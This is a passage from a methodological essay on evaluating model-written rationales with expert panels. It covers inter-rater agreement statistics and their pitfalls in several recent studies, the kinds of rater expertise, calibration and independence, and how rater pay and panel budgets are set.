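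All these coefficients count disagreement as a defect, but Amidei and colleagues argue that it often isn't one when people rate generated language. They wrote guidelines for judging questions that a reader should be able to answer from a given paragraph, and revised the guidelines over several rounds of pilot ratings and discussion. When seven people used the final version, agreement on every criterion was still below 0.67.

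They traced the disagreements to five sources:

- **Style and taste.** Some British raters found "in what city" awkward and preferred "in which city".
- **Background knowledge.** Raters who knew *Doctor Who* understood the garbled question "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?", and the others didn't.
- **Personal assumptions.** "Which team finished the regular season?" seemed meaningless to raters who assumed that every team finishes it.
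- **Common-sense inference.** A paragraph gave the city where a book was printed. Most raters accepted it as the answer to where the book was published, but one did not.
- **Attention to detail.** Some raters missed that a question asked about the "Palace of Four Windows" when the paragraph described the Palace of the Four Winds.

Amidei and colleagues conclude that guidelines strict enough to remove such differences would distort what the ratings measure and could push developers towards bland, unnatural text. They propose a range of acceptable agreement for each task. Agreement below the range would mean that the ratings are unreliable, and agreement above it would mean that the guidelines are too restrictive. In a later paper, *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) argue for using correlation to assess reliability, because most ratings of generated text score too low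 on the usual agreement scales. Correlation does not penalise a rater for being strict, but James notes that, for the same reason, it does not measure absolute agreement.

The argument is strongest for differences in taste and inference. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether an unstated premise is obvious enough to leave out without either being wrong. The argument is weaker for differences in background knowledge, which are mainly a reason to choose suitable raters. It fails for differences in attention to detail, because a lawyer who overlooks that a rationale cites the wrong clause has made a mistake. Researchers cannot tell from low agreement alone which kind of disagreement they have.

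When lawyers legitimately disagree about a rationale's coherence, their average score cannot be read in the usual way, as an estimate of one true score with individual errors averaged out. If scores of 1, 3 and 5 are all reasonable, there is no single true score for the average of 3 to estimate. It can still estimate housing lawyers' average opinion, but three people are too few to represent them well. If 30% of housing lawyers would reject a rationale's reasoning, about 34% of randomly chosen three-person panels (0.7³) would include nobody who rejects it. Researchers who attribute low agreement to legitimate differences of opinion therefore cannot also report the average as a measure of quality.

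James recommends publishing the spread of scores alongside the agreement coefficient. The tenancy study, for example, could list the rationales on which lawyers differed by two points or more, with each lawyer's reason.

Researchers can also check whether a disagreement is stable. Amidei and colleagues suggest paying more attention to each rater's consistency, because a genuine difference of judgement should persist. A single round of ratings can't separate lasting differences of opinion from noise, but researchers can do so if each lawyer scores 20 of the rationales again two weeks later without seeing the earlier scores. A lawyer who gives the same rationale a 2 both times probably has a real objection, while one who gives it a 2 and then a 4 may have been guessing.

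## What expert panels found and how far their members agreed

Agreement figures for expert panels range from close to zero to 0.99, and one study of diabetes care contains both extremes. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the panels rated and how researchers calculated the figure, so a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the study's design.

### Panels that rated rationales and reasoning

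Large buildings rely on automatic rules that raise an alarm when sensor readings meet certain conditions, and a technician must then decide what to inspect. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 of these rules into multiple-choice questions. They asked five experts to score 27 of the rationales that one model, Mistral Large, wrote for its answers. The experts used a scale from 0 to 10 for two criteria: knowledge accuracy, or whether the rationale cited the right operating principles, and operational relevance, or whether it matched how a technician would think about the alarm.

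Most of the scores were favourable, but an expert gave one rationale 2 out of 10 for misreading the main symptom of a problem with a pump. The pump's motor was running at its daily average output, although the pressure was well away from its target. The rationale treated this steady output as a sign of normal operation and attributed the problem to the pressure sensors. But the motor should have been changing speed, so the steady output pointed to a fault in the controls or a system left in manual mode.

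Agreement between the experts was low. De Silva and colleagues calculated quadratically weighted kappa for pairs of experts and got values from 0.22 to 0.28. They call this moderate, but on Landis and Koch's scale "moderate" starts at 0.41. They also report high consensus at a threshold of 8 points, about 85% for individual experts and 75% for pairs. If the first figure means that 85% of the scores were 8 or more, two experts whose scores were unrelated would both give 8 or more about 72% of the time (0.85²), barely less than the observed 75%. The experts apparently thought well of the rationales in general but hardly agreed on which ones were worse.

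The paper attributes much of the spread to one outlier and says that the other four experts agreed much more closely. This is hard to reconcile with the published kappas. Six of the ten pairs of experts exclude the outlier, so their kappas should be well above those of the other four pairs, yet the whole range is only 0.06 wide. The experts' comments suggest instead that they differed because they expected different amounts of detail for equipment such as pumps and boilers. Neither criterion, as the paper describes it, specifies how much detail a good rationale needs.

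Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAMIND*, report much higher figures, but of a different kind. They tested models on mental-health tasks, such as identifying the thinking error in a short personal statement, and had two people score 100 of the models' reasoning traces. One, a counsellor with more than 3,000 hours of practice, developed the scoring guidelines. The other had training in psychometrics (the science of psychological measurement) and was taught the guidelines. After discussing some examples, they each scored every trace independently, from 0 to 2, on four criteria. Xiao and colleagues also compared a model judge's scores on an earlier set of 70 traces with the scores the two evaluators agreed on after discussion.

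| Criterion | A trace scores well if it... | Evaluators' raw agreement | Judge's raw agreement with settled scores | Judge's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology parsimony | uses only the psychological terms it needs | 92% | 74% | 0.43 |
| Step adequacy | has no step that a reader could remove | 83% | 69% | 0.48 |
| Logical coherence | supports its claims from the input or earlier steps | 85% | 100% | 1.00 |
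| Informativeness | adds evidence or qualifications that matter to the decision | 86% | 86% | 0.48 |

The evaluators' agreement figures are not corrected for chance, but the judge's results give a rough idea of how much a correction would change them. For informativeness, the judge's 86% agreement gave a kappa of only 0.48, which implies chance agreement of about 72%, so one score must have been very common. For step adequacy, the implied chance agreement is only 40%. If chance agreement were the same between the two evaluators, their kappas would be about 0.82 for terminology, 0.72 for step adequacy and 0.49 for informativeness. Informativeness has the second-highest raw agreement in the table, but its kappa would be the lowest of these three.

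The judge's perfect result for coherence is surprising, because the two evaluators had differed on 15 of 100 traces when they worked alone. This may be partly because the judge was compared only with the scores they settled on after discussion. In one case, a speaker called an objectively strong football performance a "terrible game". Both evaluators accepted the model's label for the thinking error, but one gave the reasoning 2 for coherence and the other 1, because it repeated the speaker's verdict as though it might be a fact. A judge could match every settled score without resolving such cases any better than a person would. But the same judge missed the settled score on about a quarter of the traces for terminology and almost a third for step adequacy, so the coherence result needs repeating on new traces.

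#### Passages from court cases

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find that a state had violated people's rights. They used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the passages in the case file behind each prediction. Because these rationales are selected passages, the results may not apply to explanations that a model writes itself.

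The disagreement in the title is between one expert and the two techniques. A first legal expert chose supporting passages in ten cases. A second expert then read three documents for each case, one with only the first expert's passages, one with only MaRC's and one with only ISR's. For each document, the second expert decided whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one. Nine of ISR's ten selections and seven of MaRC's failed on both counts. Many of the techniques' passages were fragments a lawyer could not use, such as "stated that, based". The first expert had mostly selected whole paragraphs, which the second expert found sufficient far more often.

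The study used only one expert, so it could not measure agreement between experts. Its wide confidence intervals are for the agreement between that expert and each of three model judges. On sufficiency, without examples, Llama had a kappa of 0.40 (interval 0.05 to 0.71) and Gemma had a kappa of −0.03 (interval −0.35 to 0.31). Llama may therefore be a fairly good substitute for this expert or almost useless. The 30 documents also come from only ten cases, so they contain less information than documents from 30 separate cases would.

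While preparing the study, Namazov and colleagues measured agreement between legal experts on five other cases. The experts marked each passage as supporting a violation or not, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's. ISR's lower alpha is probably due to how rarely the experts found a passage supportive, rather than to more disagreement. A majority marked only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 as supportive. At these rates, both alphas correspond to pairs of experts giving the same label about 96% of the time. The researchers later dropped this part of the evaluation because single passages gave so little information about the outcome.

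### Panels that rated advice

Some larger panels rated advice, not rationales. They are useful here as evidence about how experts behave when they fill in the same form.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 practising managers to score a model's responses to ten business decisions. Each response recommended an action, justified it and outlined a plan. The managers gave scores from 1 to 5 for adherence to the stated constraints, agreement with the recommendation, quality of the justification and actionability. The rank correlation between two managers' scores averaged only 0.158.

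The managers' mean scores were between 4.45 and 4.66 on all four criteria, which helps explain the low correlation. When nearly every response gets a 4 or a 5, the ranking depends on which managers happened to give a 4 instead of a 5. The managers may have agreed that all ten responses were good, but a correlation doesn't measure that kind of agreement.

The researchers then compared a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the panel's average scores and found a correlation of 0.715. They conclude that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than experts follow one another. This comparison favours the judge, because the judge was compared with an average of 16 people and each manager with only one other person. An average contains much less noise. A fairer benchmark is the correlation between one manager and the average of the other 15, which should be about 0.34 if any two managers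 correlate at 0.158. The judge's correlation is still well above this. But the judge scored about a point lower than the managers, with a mean of 3.53 against 4.58, and came within one point of their average on only 57.5% of the scores. It could help to rank responses, but a pass mark set by the managers would not work for its scores.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CDTD-Agent*, collected six care plans for one complicated case of diabetes. Three came from general chatbots, two from doctors and one from the researchers' own system, which looks up medical sources before it answers. Thirty senior clinicians, who did not know where the plans came from, scored each one from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The researchers' system scored significantly higher than all three chatbots on five of the criteria.

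The absolute-agreement ICC for a single clinician was 0.771 for the appropriateness of Western medical treatment but only 0.045 for diagnostic consistency (whether the diagnosis fitted established knowledge). The article's means, standard deviations and confidence intervals are enough to estimate the ICCs for the other six criteria, and the same calculation reproduces both published values.

| Criterion | Lowest and highest mean for a plan | Typical standard deviation between clinicians | ICC, one clinician |
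|---|---|---|---|
| Western medical treatment | 1.37 and 4.07 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Safety | 2.73 and 4.40 | 0.92 | about 0.41 |
| Traditional Chinese treatment | 3.33 and 4.33 | 0.93 | about 0.13 |
| Evidence adherence | 3.60 and 4.47 | 0.87 | about 0.11 |
| Choice of examinations | 3.63 and 4.37 | 0.89 | about 0.08 |
| Health management | 3.63 and 4.27 | 0.85 | about 0.08 |
| Personalisation | 3.60 and 4.23 | 0.89 | about 0.07 |
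| Diagnostic consistency | 3.70 and 4.33 | 0.91 | 0.045 |

The clinicians' scores for the same plan varied by similar amounts on every criterion, but the plans' scores were further apart on some criteria than on others. On Western treatment, the best plan scored 2.7 points higher than the worst, so the clinicians' differences were small by comparison. On diagnosis, the gap was 0.63 points, smaller than the typical difference between two clinicians. If the plans had differed as little on treatment as on diagnosis, the ICC for treatment would have been about 0.06, even though the clinicians disagreed by the same amount.

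Even the ICC of 0.77, for Western treatment, reflects only the gap between two groups of plans. The three chatbots' plans had mean scores of 1.37 to 1.60, while those from the doctors and the researchers' system had means of 3.93 to 4.07. Within either group, the means are so close that the ICC would be about zero. The clinicians agreed that the chatbots' plans were bad, but we can't tell from their scores which of the other three was best.

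### Do concrete criteria produce more agreement?

Experts probably agree more on a concrete question, such as whether a rationale contains needless jargon, than on a broad one, such as whether it is informative. The published panels only weakly support this.

The diabetes panel offers the best comparison, because the same clinicians read the same plans for every criterion. Diagnostic consistency, which is about as concrete as any item on the form, had the lowest ICC, while safety, a broad criterion covering drug interactions, side effects and other risks, had the second highest. The order of the ICCs closely follows how much the plans differed on each criterion and has no obvious connection with how concrete the criteria are. The standard deviations in the table are a better guide to a criterion's difficulty, since they don't depend on how much the plans differ. They are lowest for Western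 treatment, perhaps partly because its scores were near the bottom of the scale and had little room to vary.

The results from Xiao and colleagues fit the idea somewhat better. Terminology, the most concrete criterion, had the highest raw agreement, and informativeness probably falls to a low rank after correction for chance. Step adequacy fits less well. Whether a reader could remove a step without loss is a fairly specific question, but this criterion had the lowest raw agreement, because the evaluators still had to judge whether a step was necessary or merely compressible, and they could differ. With 100 traces and two evaluators, the gaps between 83%, 85% and 86% are also far too small to interpret.

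In the managerial study, before the managers rated anything, three academics in business administration read 15 of the decision tasks and identified the types of ambiguity in each. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.731, while the managers' mean correlation was 0.158. This contrast is consistent with concrete questions improving agreement, but other differences could have produced it. The researchers had planted the ambiguities, so each of the academics' tasks had a correct answer, and the two groups differed in profession, in the material they judged and in how their agreement was measured.

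The remaining data are too thin to compare agreement between criteria. De Silva and colleagues give one range of kappas for both of their criteria. Ozturk Birim and colleagues don't report agreement between managers for each criterion, only correlations between the model judge and the panel's average, which were 0.92 for justification quality, 0.90 for constraint adherence, 0.70 for agreement with the recommendation and 0.53 for actionability. With ten responses, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.87 around 0.53 and from about 0.67 to 0.98 around 0.92, so even the highest and lowest correlations may not really differ. Justification quality, one of the broader criteria on that form, also had a slightly higher correlation than constraint adherence, the most concrete.

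A cleaner test would have the same panel score the same rationales on a broad criterion and a concrete version of it, using rationales that differ clearly on both. In the tenancy study, one group of lawyers could score "logical coherence" while another counted the conclusions that don't follow. The researchers would also have to publish the spread of the rationales' average scores, because comparing the two groups' ICCs would mislead if the rationales differed more on one version than on the other.

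### Why the highest and lowest figures are hard to compare

The reliability of 0.99 for Western treatment in the diabetes study is for ratings averaged over 30 clinicians. The same averaging raises the ICC for diagnostic consistency from 0.045 to 0.585.

To make the panels more comparable, the table below uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how reliable an average over three raters would have been for each panel. The calculation treats kappas and correlations as single-rater ICCs, although they are only roughly equivalent.

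| Panel and material | One rater | Mean of three | Mean of the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Silva and colleagues, rationales | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 (5 experts) |
| Ozturk Birim and colleagues, managerial advice | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.75 (16 managers) |
| Zhang and colleagues, diagnosis | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.59 (30 clinicians) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Western treatment | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 (30 clinicians) |

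The three lower rows for single raters would be a misleading guide to experts in general, since two of them come from ratings of near-identical or uniformly good texts. They still matter to a researcher planning a panel of three, because competing models often write rationales of similar quality, and an average with a reliability of 0.36 or 0.50 is a poor measure of any one rationale. The figure for the maintenance experts is also close to the 27% of variance that reflected real differences in the mental-health panel described earlier, although that panel rated responses, not rationales.

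Contact between raters can also raise the agreement rate. In another part of their project, Xiao and colleagues had two psychiatrists score summaries of medical reviews, then check each other's scores and record whether they agreed. They disagreed on 16 of 120 summaries, an agreement rate of 87%. That is close to the 86% for informativeness, but it is weaker evidence of agreement because the two evaluators of informativeness had worked independently. A rater who only has to accept or reject a colleague's score will probably accept it in a close case. Agreement after a consensus meeting is even weaker evidence, because the purpose of the meeting is to remove disagreement.

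The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of statistic. The second legal expert read whole paragraphs alongside strings of broken phrases, and almost any lawyer would have sorted most of them the same way. If a panel had scored those 30 documents, its members could have reached a high coefficient by recognising nonsense, even if they would have disagreed about two competent legal arguments. Researchers who include deliberately bad rationales to check raters' attention should therefore exclude those rationales when calculating agreement.

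Uniformly good texts have the opposite effect, so the managers' low correlation does not show that they were poor raters.

### Experts can agree and still be wrong

Agreement among panel members does not establish that they are right. The three academics in the managerial study worked on 15 tasks with an answer key, so their accuracy could be measured. The two who agreed most closely (kappa 0.80) were the most accurate of the three (93.3%) and the least accurate (80.0%). With so few tasks, this could easily be chance, but readers could not have told from the kappas alone which expert was more accurate.

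Experience in a field does not guarantee the right answer either. In a separate test by De Silva and colleagues, nine engineering practitioners averaged 45.0% on 40 of the maintenance questions. None of the nine correctly answered 12 of those questions, but frontier models got ten of the 12 right. If these practitioners had rated rationales for the same questions, they might have agreed on low ratings for sound ones. However, the questions come from the rules of one long-running programme, so some of the practitioners' errors may reflect different habits of diagnosis.

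The diabetes study raises a similar doubt about the criterion with the highest agreement. Zhang and colleagues later had two clinicians check how fully each chatbot had covered eight areas of Western treatment. Doubao covered five adequately and the other two chatbots none, yet Doubao had received the lowest score for Western treatment, 1.37. The thirty clinicians who gave the scores may have had a good reason, since Doubao's plan had gaps in the treatment of blood sugar, and one serious error could outweigh broad coverage. But they didn't record their reasons, so nobody can check. They also gave the same plan 4.00 for evidence adherence, which is hard to reconcile with their judgment that its Western treatment was almost completely unreasonable.

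Agreement within one panel also does not show that another panel would agree. The 16 managers form 120 pairs, whose correlations ranged from about −0.24 to 0.88. With the same ten responses and the same form, a study using two of these managers could have reported excellent agreement or found that its experts tended to rank the responses in opposite orders, depending on which pair it hired.

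## Raters' expertise and pay

The experts in one study may have little in common with those in another. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used eight university students who had tutored mathematics for an average of 35 months. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 people with backgrounds in writing, 23 of whom were still studying for a master's degree or doctorate. *AI Consilium* (2026) had a panel of six physicians who each covered several neighbouring specialties.

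### Four kinds of expertise

A housing lawyer who knows the subject can see that a rationale misstates the rule on fair wear and tear. Assessing texts is a separate skill, and a lecturer who marks essays may spot a missing step in an argument about an unfamiliar field. Training on the rubric teaches raters what a score of 3 means in this study. A tenant without legal training is the intended reader, so if the tenant is confused, the rationale is probably unclear.

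People with one kind of expertise may lack another. A cardiologist can judge whether a diagnosis follows from the test results, but a patient can better judge whether the explanation is clear, because the cardiologist may no longer notice which words need explaining. The criteria in the tenancy study would divide roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Suitable raters | Risk with other raters |
|---|---|---|
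| Comprehension by the reader | Tenants | Lawyers understand terms that tenants don't |
| Relevance to the question | Careful readers trained on the rubric | Untrained raters may reward interesting digressions |
| Relevance to the tenant's situation | Lawyers | Tenants may not know which facts matter legally |
| Validity, with every premise stated | People used to assessing arguments | Others may judge the conclusion instead of the inference |
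| Validity, with a legal rule left out | Lawyers | Others can't supply the missing rule |
| Accuracy of the law | Lawyers | A confident error may look correct |

Dividing the criteria also saves experts' expensive time. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) dropped clarity from the psychiatrists' form to avoid overwhelming them, leaving accuracy, completeness and safety. The researchers instead estimated readability with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses word and sentence length. The formula can't detect when a diagnosis with a short name is left unexplained, so a few patients would have been better judges of clarity.

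Subject knowledge can be very narrow. *AI Consilium* gave physicians only cases in their own fields, and *CLR-voyance* (2026) told its four physicians to skip any case they felt underqualified to judge. Letting raters skip cases depends on their knowing their limits. The engineering practitioners averaged 45% on maintenance questions in their own profession, so a few test questions with known answers may be a better measure of expertise than a job title.

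### Comparisons of experts and lay raters

Experts and lay people can reach different conclusions about the same explanations. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of explaining automated predictions about loan applications and diabetes risk. Nine AI researchers and practitioners and eleven lay people saw two replies to each of 20 user questions, one filled in from a template and one written by a language model from the same information, and scored them from 1 to 5. The table shows the raters' average scores for factual correctness.

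| Type of explanation | Experts, template | Experts, model | Lay, template | Lay, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of each input | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| What would change the prediction | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| **All** | **4.54** | **3.82** | **3.59** | **3.79** |

Experts found the model's replies less accurate than the templates. Lay raters slightly favoured the model, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.42). Feustel and colleagues also tentatively conclude that experts rated the model's replies as less accurate than lay people did. The overall averages don't support this, because the two groups gave the model almost the same score (3.82 and 3.79). They disagreed mainly about the templates, which experts scored almost a point higher. Some templates were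 technical and clumsily worded, so lay raters may have marked accurate statements down for their style.

The experts were clearly harsher on the model only when it explained how important each input was. The model sometimes misread which way the bars in a chart pointed, so the experts probably noticed real errors. But some participants had trouble seeing the charts, and agreement about factual correctness was close to zero in both groups, even among each group's three most consistent raters. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how accurate any single reply was.

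Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied replies to people in distress, not rationales. A reply might soothe the person, reframe the situation or endorse the person's view of it, for instance by agreeing that a friend had behaved badly. Two raters from a professional counselling programme coded 60 replies, and 94 lay people coded replies from a larger set that included those 60.

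| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | Reliability of one lay rater (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The majority of lay raters found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. They also rated replies written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the model judges found more endorsement in the friend's replies. A panel that scored only helpfulness would have missed this difference.

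Clinical training may not explain the whole gap between the groups. Each expert coded 60 replies and each lay person only three, so the experts had far more practice with the rubric. The experts' agreement on endorsement was also modest, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Averaging helped the lay raters considerably. The mean of about three lay ratings agreed with the experts' mean at 0.41 on endorsement, which is about as well as the experts agreed with each other. However, averages are less noisy than individual scores.

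Some studies give experts and lay people different criteria, suited to each group. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians scored 90 model-written answers to patients' questions for qualities such as accuracy, logical consistency and potential harm. Ten lay people scored the same answers for ease of understanding, trustworthiness and actionability. The physicians' ratings differed between the three models, with ChatGPT scoring highest for accuracy and completeness, but the lay ratings were uniformly favourable. Since the groups used different criteria, this does not show that lay people would have missed the differences in accuracy, as all three models may have written clearly.

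The study also found that the ChatGPT answers physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. If this holds more widely, choosing a model on physicians' scores alone could give patients worse answers. However, the researchers tested 45 correlations, comparing five medical criteria with three lay criteria for each of three models. About two of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if none of the criteria were related.

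Experts and lay people sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, therapists and general participants both tended to rate model-written answers above therapist-written ones. Such agreement does not prove accuracy, especially when neither group can check the facts. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that people gave the highest ratings to a type of explanation that could not correctly describe the user's preferences or how the recommendation system worked. Longer explanations also tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.46).

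Lay raters may differ from the intended readers. The lay participants in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* had an average age of about 25, and those in the emotional-support study judged replies to other people's problems. For the tenancy study, people who had recently argued with a landlord about a deposit would be better judges of comprehension than students who had never rented a flat.

### Screening, training and independence

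Researchers often screen crowdworkers by their record on the platform. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) required more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. This keeps out people who often submit unusable work, but it is little evidence that the remaining workers can follow an argument. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) required a qualification test instead. A test is more relevant to the task, but if its answer key contains debatable judgements, it will select people who share the researchers' opinions.

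Selecting raters by their agreement carries a similar risk. Feng and colleagues chose the five experts who agreed most with the others to re-check all the annotations for public release. These experts may have been the most careful, but they may also have held the most conventional views about writing. A rater who alone notices a subtle error would have a low agreement score. Researchers could instead test candidates on rationales with planted errors, so that raters get credit for finding an error even when most others miss it.

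Calibration can reduce misunderstandings, but it may also spread the preferences of whoever leads the discussion. If a senior lawyer persuades two colleagues that a good rationale must cite statute, their later agreement partly reflects that lawyer's taste. The ten physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) rated without discussion or calibration, so their agreement shows how far physicians share a standard on their own, though any misunderstanding of the rating form could persist. Researchers can get some of both benefits by having raters score a few items independently before the calibration session and publishing agreement before and after it.

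Training examples should not appear in the main study, because raters would remember the agreed scores. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, trained its physicians on three example tasks and excluded them from the main study.

Raters also need to stay independent during the actual scoring. *MedPRMBench* (2026) had one physician annotate each chain of medical reasoning and another check the work. To measure agreement, it had two physicians annotate 1,000 chains separately. They agreed on whether a step was wrong for 84.7% of the steps, without correction for chance.

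Long forms and long days can make raters careless. *AI Consilium* asked physicians for up to 27 scores per case: eight for each of three texts, plus three more questions. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), which had doctoral-level annotators look for contradictions between peer reviews, limited each person to six hours a day, enough for 9 to 12 pairs of reviews at 30 to 40 minutes each. The limit was an untested precaution. At four minutes per rationale, a housing lawyer could score 90 rationales in six hours, probably too many to read carefully. Shuffling the items stops fatigue from systematically favouring one model, but fatigue still adds noise to the scores. The researchers could repeat a few early rationales near the end of the session to see how much each lawyer's scores had drifted.

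Authors are convenient raters because they know the subject and the rubric and cost nothing extra. But they know which result would help their paper and may recognise their own system's style even when its name is hidden. Colleagues and friends may guess what the authors hope to find. Feustel and colleagues recruited their lay raters from their personal networks, so those raters may have been more cooperative or more familiar with AI than a typical member of the public. If authors must rate, they can publish their scores separately from outsiders' scores.

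Outside experts can have conflicts of interest too. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians declared any conflicts involving the tested models, related products or organisations that develop medical guidelines. A physician with a direct conflict did not take part in the final decision on the affected criterion.

### What raters earn

Ratings from crowdworkers used to cost a few cents. Chen and colleagues had three workers assess each rationale and paid $0.08 per assessment. They evaluated four types of rationale for 230 questions, so the ratings cost about $221 before platform fees.

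Jiang and colleagues paid $0.05 per rationale, which they estimated at about $10 an hour. To earn that, a worker would need to rate 200 rationales an hour, or one every 18 seconds. One of their examples contains about 56 words, including the question and answer. At 240 words a minute, reading it takes 14 seconds, which leaves four seconds to decide whether the rationale justifies the answer and how much information it adds. The estimate is plausible only if workers read quickly and most rationales are short.

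Specialist raters cost more than non-specialists. In 2019, medical professionals hired through the freelance platform Upwork marked the evidence in medical articles at an average cost of $13 per document. Each document took about 31 minutes, so the rate was roughly $25 an hour.

Recent hourly rates for clinicians vary. *Sense and Sensitivity* paid $200 an hour to physicians in the United States and $125 to those elsewhere. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) valued clinicians' time at $100 an hour. Its 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing and validating 3,108 scoring rubrics, or 17.7 minutes and about $29.50 per rubric. This work was more creative than rating, but it shows that preparing good criteria can cost as much as applying them.

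At the other extreme, *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 to compare two answers and check them against a detailed rubric. Each comparison took about 30 minutes, so they earned around $8 an hour. The paper calls this competitive and well above the market rate for text annotation, but annotation rates are the wrong benchmark for work that requires a medical licence. Local wages may explain part of the 25-fold gap with the American physicians' rate, but probably not all of it.

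Feng and colleagues paid their writing experts $10 for a set of nine assessments, or $1.11 each. They don't report how long a set took. At five minutes per assessment, the experts would have earned about $13 an hour, and at ten minutes, less than $7.

### What a panel costs

The basic cost of a panel is:

cost = experts × rationales × minutes per rationale / 60 × hourly rate

Paying three experts $60 an hour to rate 100 rationales each, at four minutes per rationale, costs 3 × 100 × 4/60 × $60 = $1,200. The same 20 hours would cost very different amounts at the pay rates above.

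| Hourly rate | Source of the rate | Cost of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | *ProMedical* | $160 |
| $60 | The example | $1,200 |
| $100 | *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | $2,000 |
| $125 | *Sense and Sensitivity*, outside the United States | $2,500 |
| $200 | *Sense and Sensitivity*, United States | $4,000 |

Training, platform fees and repeat ratings are extra. One hour of training for each of the three experts would raise the cost of the example from $1,200 to $1,380.

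With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between more experts and more items. The table below uses the invented variances from the earlier mixed-model example to show how precisely different panels would estimate one model's lead over another. Each question has two rationales, one from each model. The $1,200 budget pays only for rating, while the $1,380 budget also pays for an hour of training for each lawyer.

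| Lawyers | Questions for $1,200, no training | Standard error | Questions for $1,380, with training | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 0.22 | 78 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.19 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.18 | 27 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.19 | 9 | 0.24 |

Panels of three and five lawyers give similar standard errors, but five is better if the result should apply to lawyers in general, because the multiplier for a 95% interval falls from 4.30 to 2.78. Ten lawyers would be too many, because paying to train them would leave too little money for questions.

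The best split depends on the purpose. Researchers need several opinions on every rationale to decide whether each one is safe to show to tenants. To find out which kinds of question cause problems, they need more questions, even if fewer lawyers read each rationale.

Researchers can measure how much raters differ and still cover a wide range of questions by having everyone rate some items and dividing the rest among them. In the German study, all ten physicians rated the same 200 items, and two physicians rated each of another 3,600. This required 9,200 ratings instead of the 38,000 needed for everyone to rate everything. The tenancy researchers could give all their lawyers the same 20 rationales and divide the others among them, provided that the same lawyers rate both models' rationales for each question.

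### Whether better pay produces better ratings

Higher pay could improve ratings by attracting better-qualified people or by making the same people more careful. The pay figures above can't show whether it does either. *Sense and Sensitivity* paid physicians two rates for the same work, but the two groups worked in different countries, so any difference in their ratings could reflect training or medical practice instead of pay.

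Higher pay may not make raters more accurate. In experiments with online workers, Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that it led people to complete more tasks but did not improve their accuracy. Those tasks were simple, such as putting images in order. A lawyer deciding whether to spend another five minutes on a difficult rationale faces a different choice, and evidence about paid experts in that position is lacking. Researchers could randomly offer lawyers $60 or $120 an hour after they had agreed to take part, then compare how many planted errors each group found. The offer would come too late to affect who applied, so any difference would reflect effort.

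The method of payment may matter as much as the amount. Suppose the tenancy researchers pay $4 per rationale, expecting each to take four minutes. A lawyer who skims each one in two minutes earns $120 an hour, while one who spends ten minutes on a difficult rationale earns $24 an hour. Per-item pay therefore rewards haste on difficult rationales, where care is most useful. It also discourages lawyers from choosing "cannot judge" if that answer is unpaid. *ProMedical* describes its $4 payment as an incentive for meticulous reasoning, but a physician could have doubled their hourly rate by working twice as fast.

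Paying per item can also result in much lower hourly pay than researchers intend. In the 2019 evidence-marking project, crowdworkers working on another part of the data received $1.50 for each long document. They earned about $4.30 an hour because each document took 21 minutes on average, longer than the researchers had expected.

Hourly pay avoids penalising raters for hard items. *When Reviews Disagree* used it because the reviews varied in length and difficulty, and paid standard wages for doctoral research assistants. But hourly pay can reward slowness, and experts working at home may record their time inaccurately. For a small panel, researchers could time a pilot, agree a fixed fee for the expected hours and pay for any reasonable extra time. This keeps the budget fairly predictable and avoids leaving raters unpaid when items take longer than expected.

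Experts who give up paid work to rate rationales deserve a reasonable wage, including for training and for items they have to skip, whether or not the pay improves their ratings. Unusually low pay may also limit the panel to people who need the money or owe the researchers a favour.

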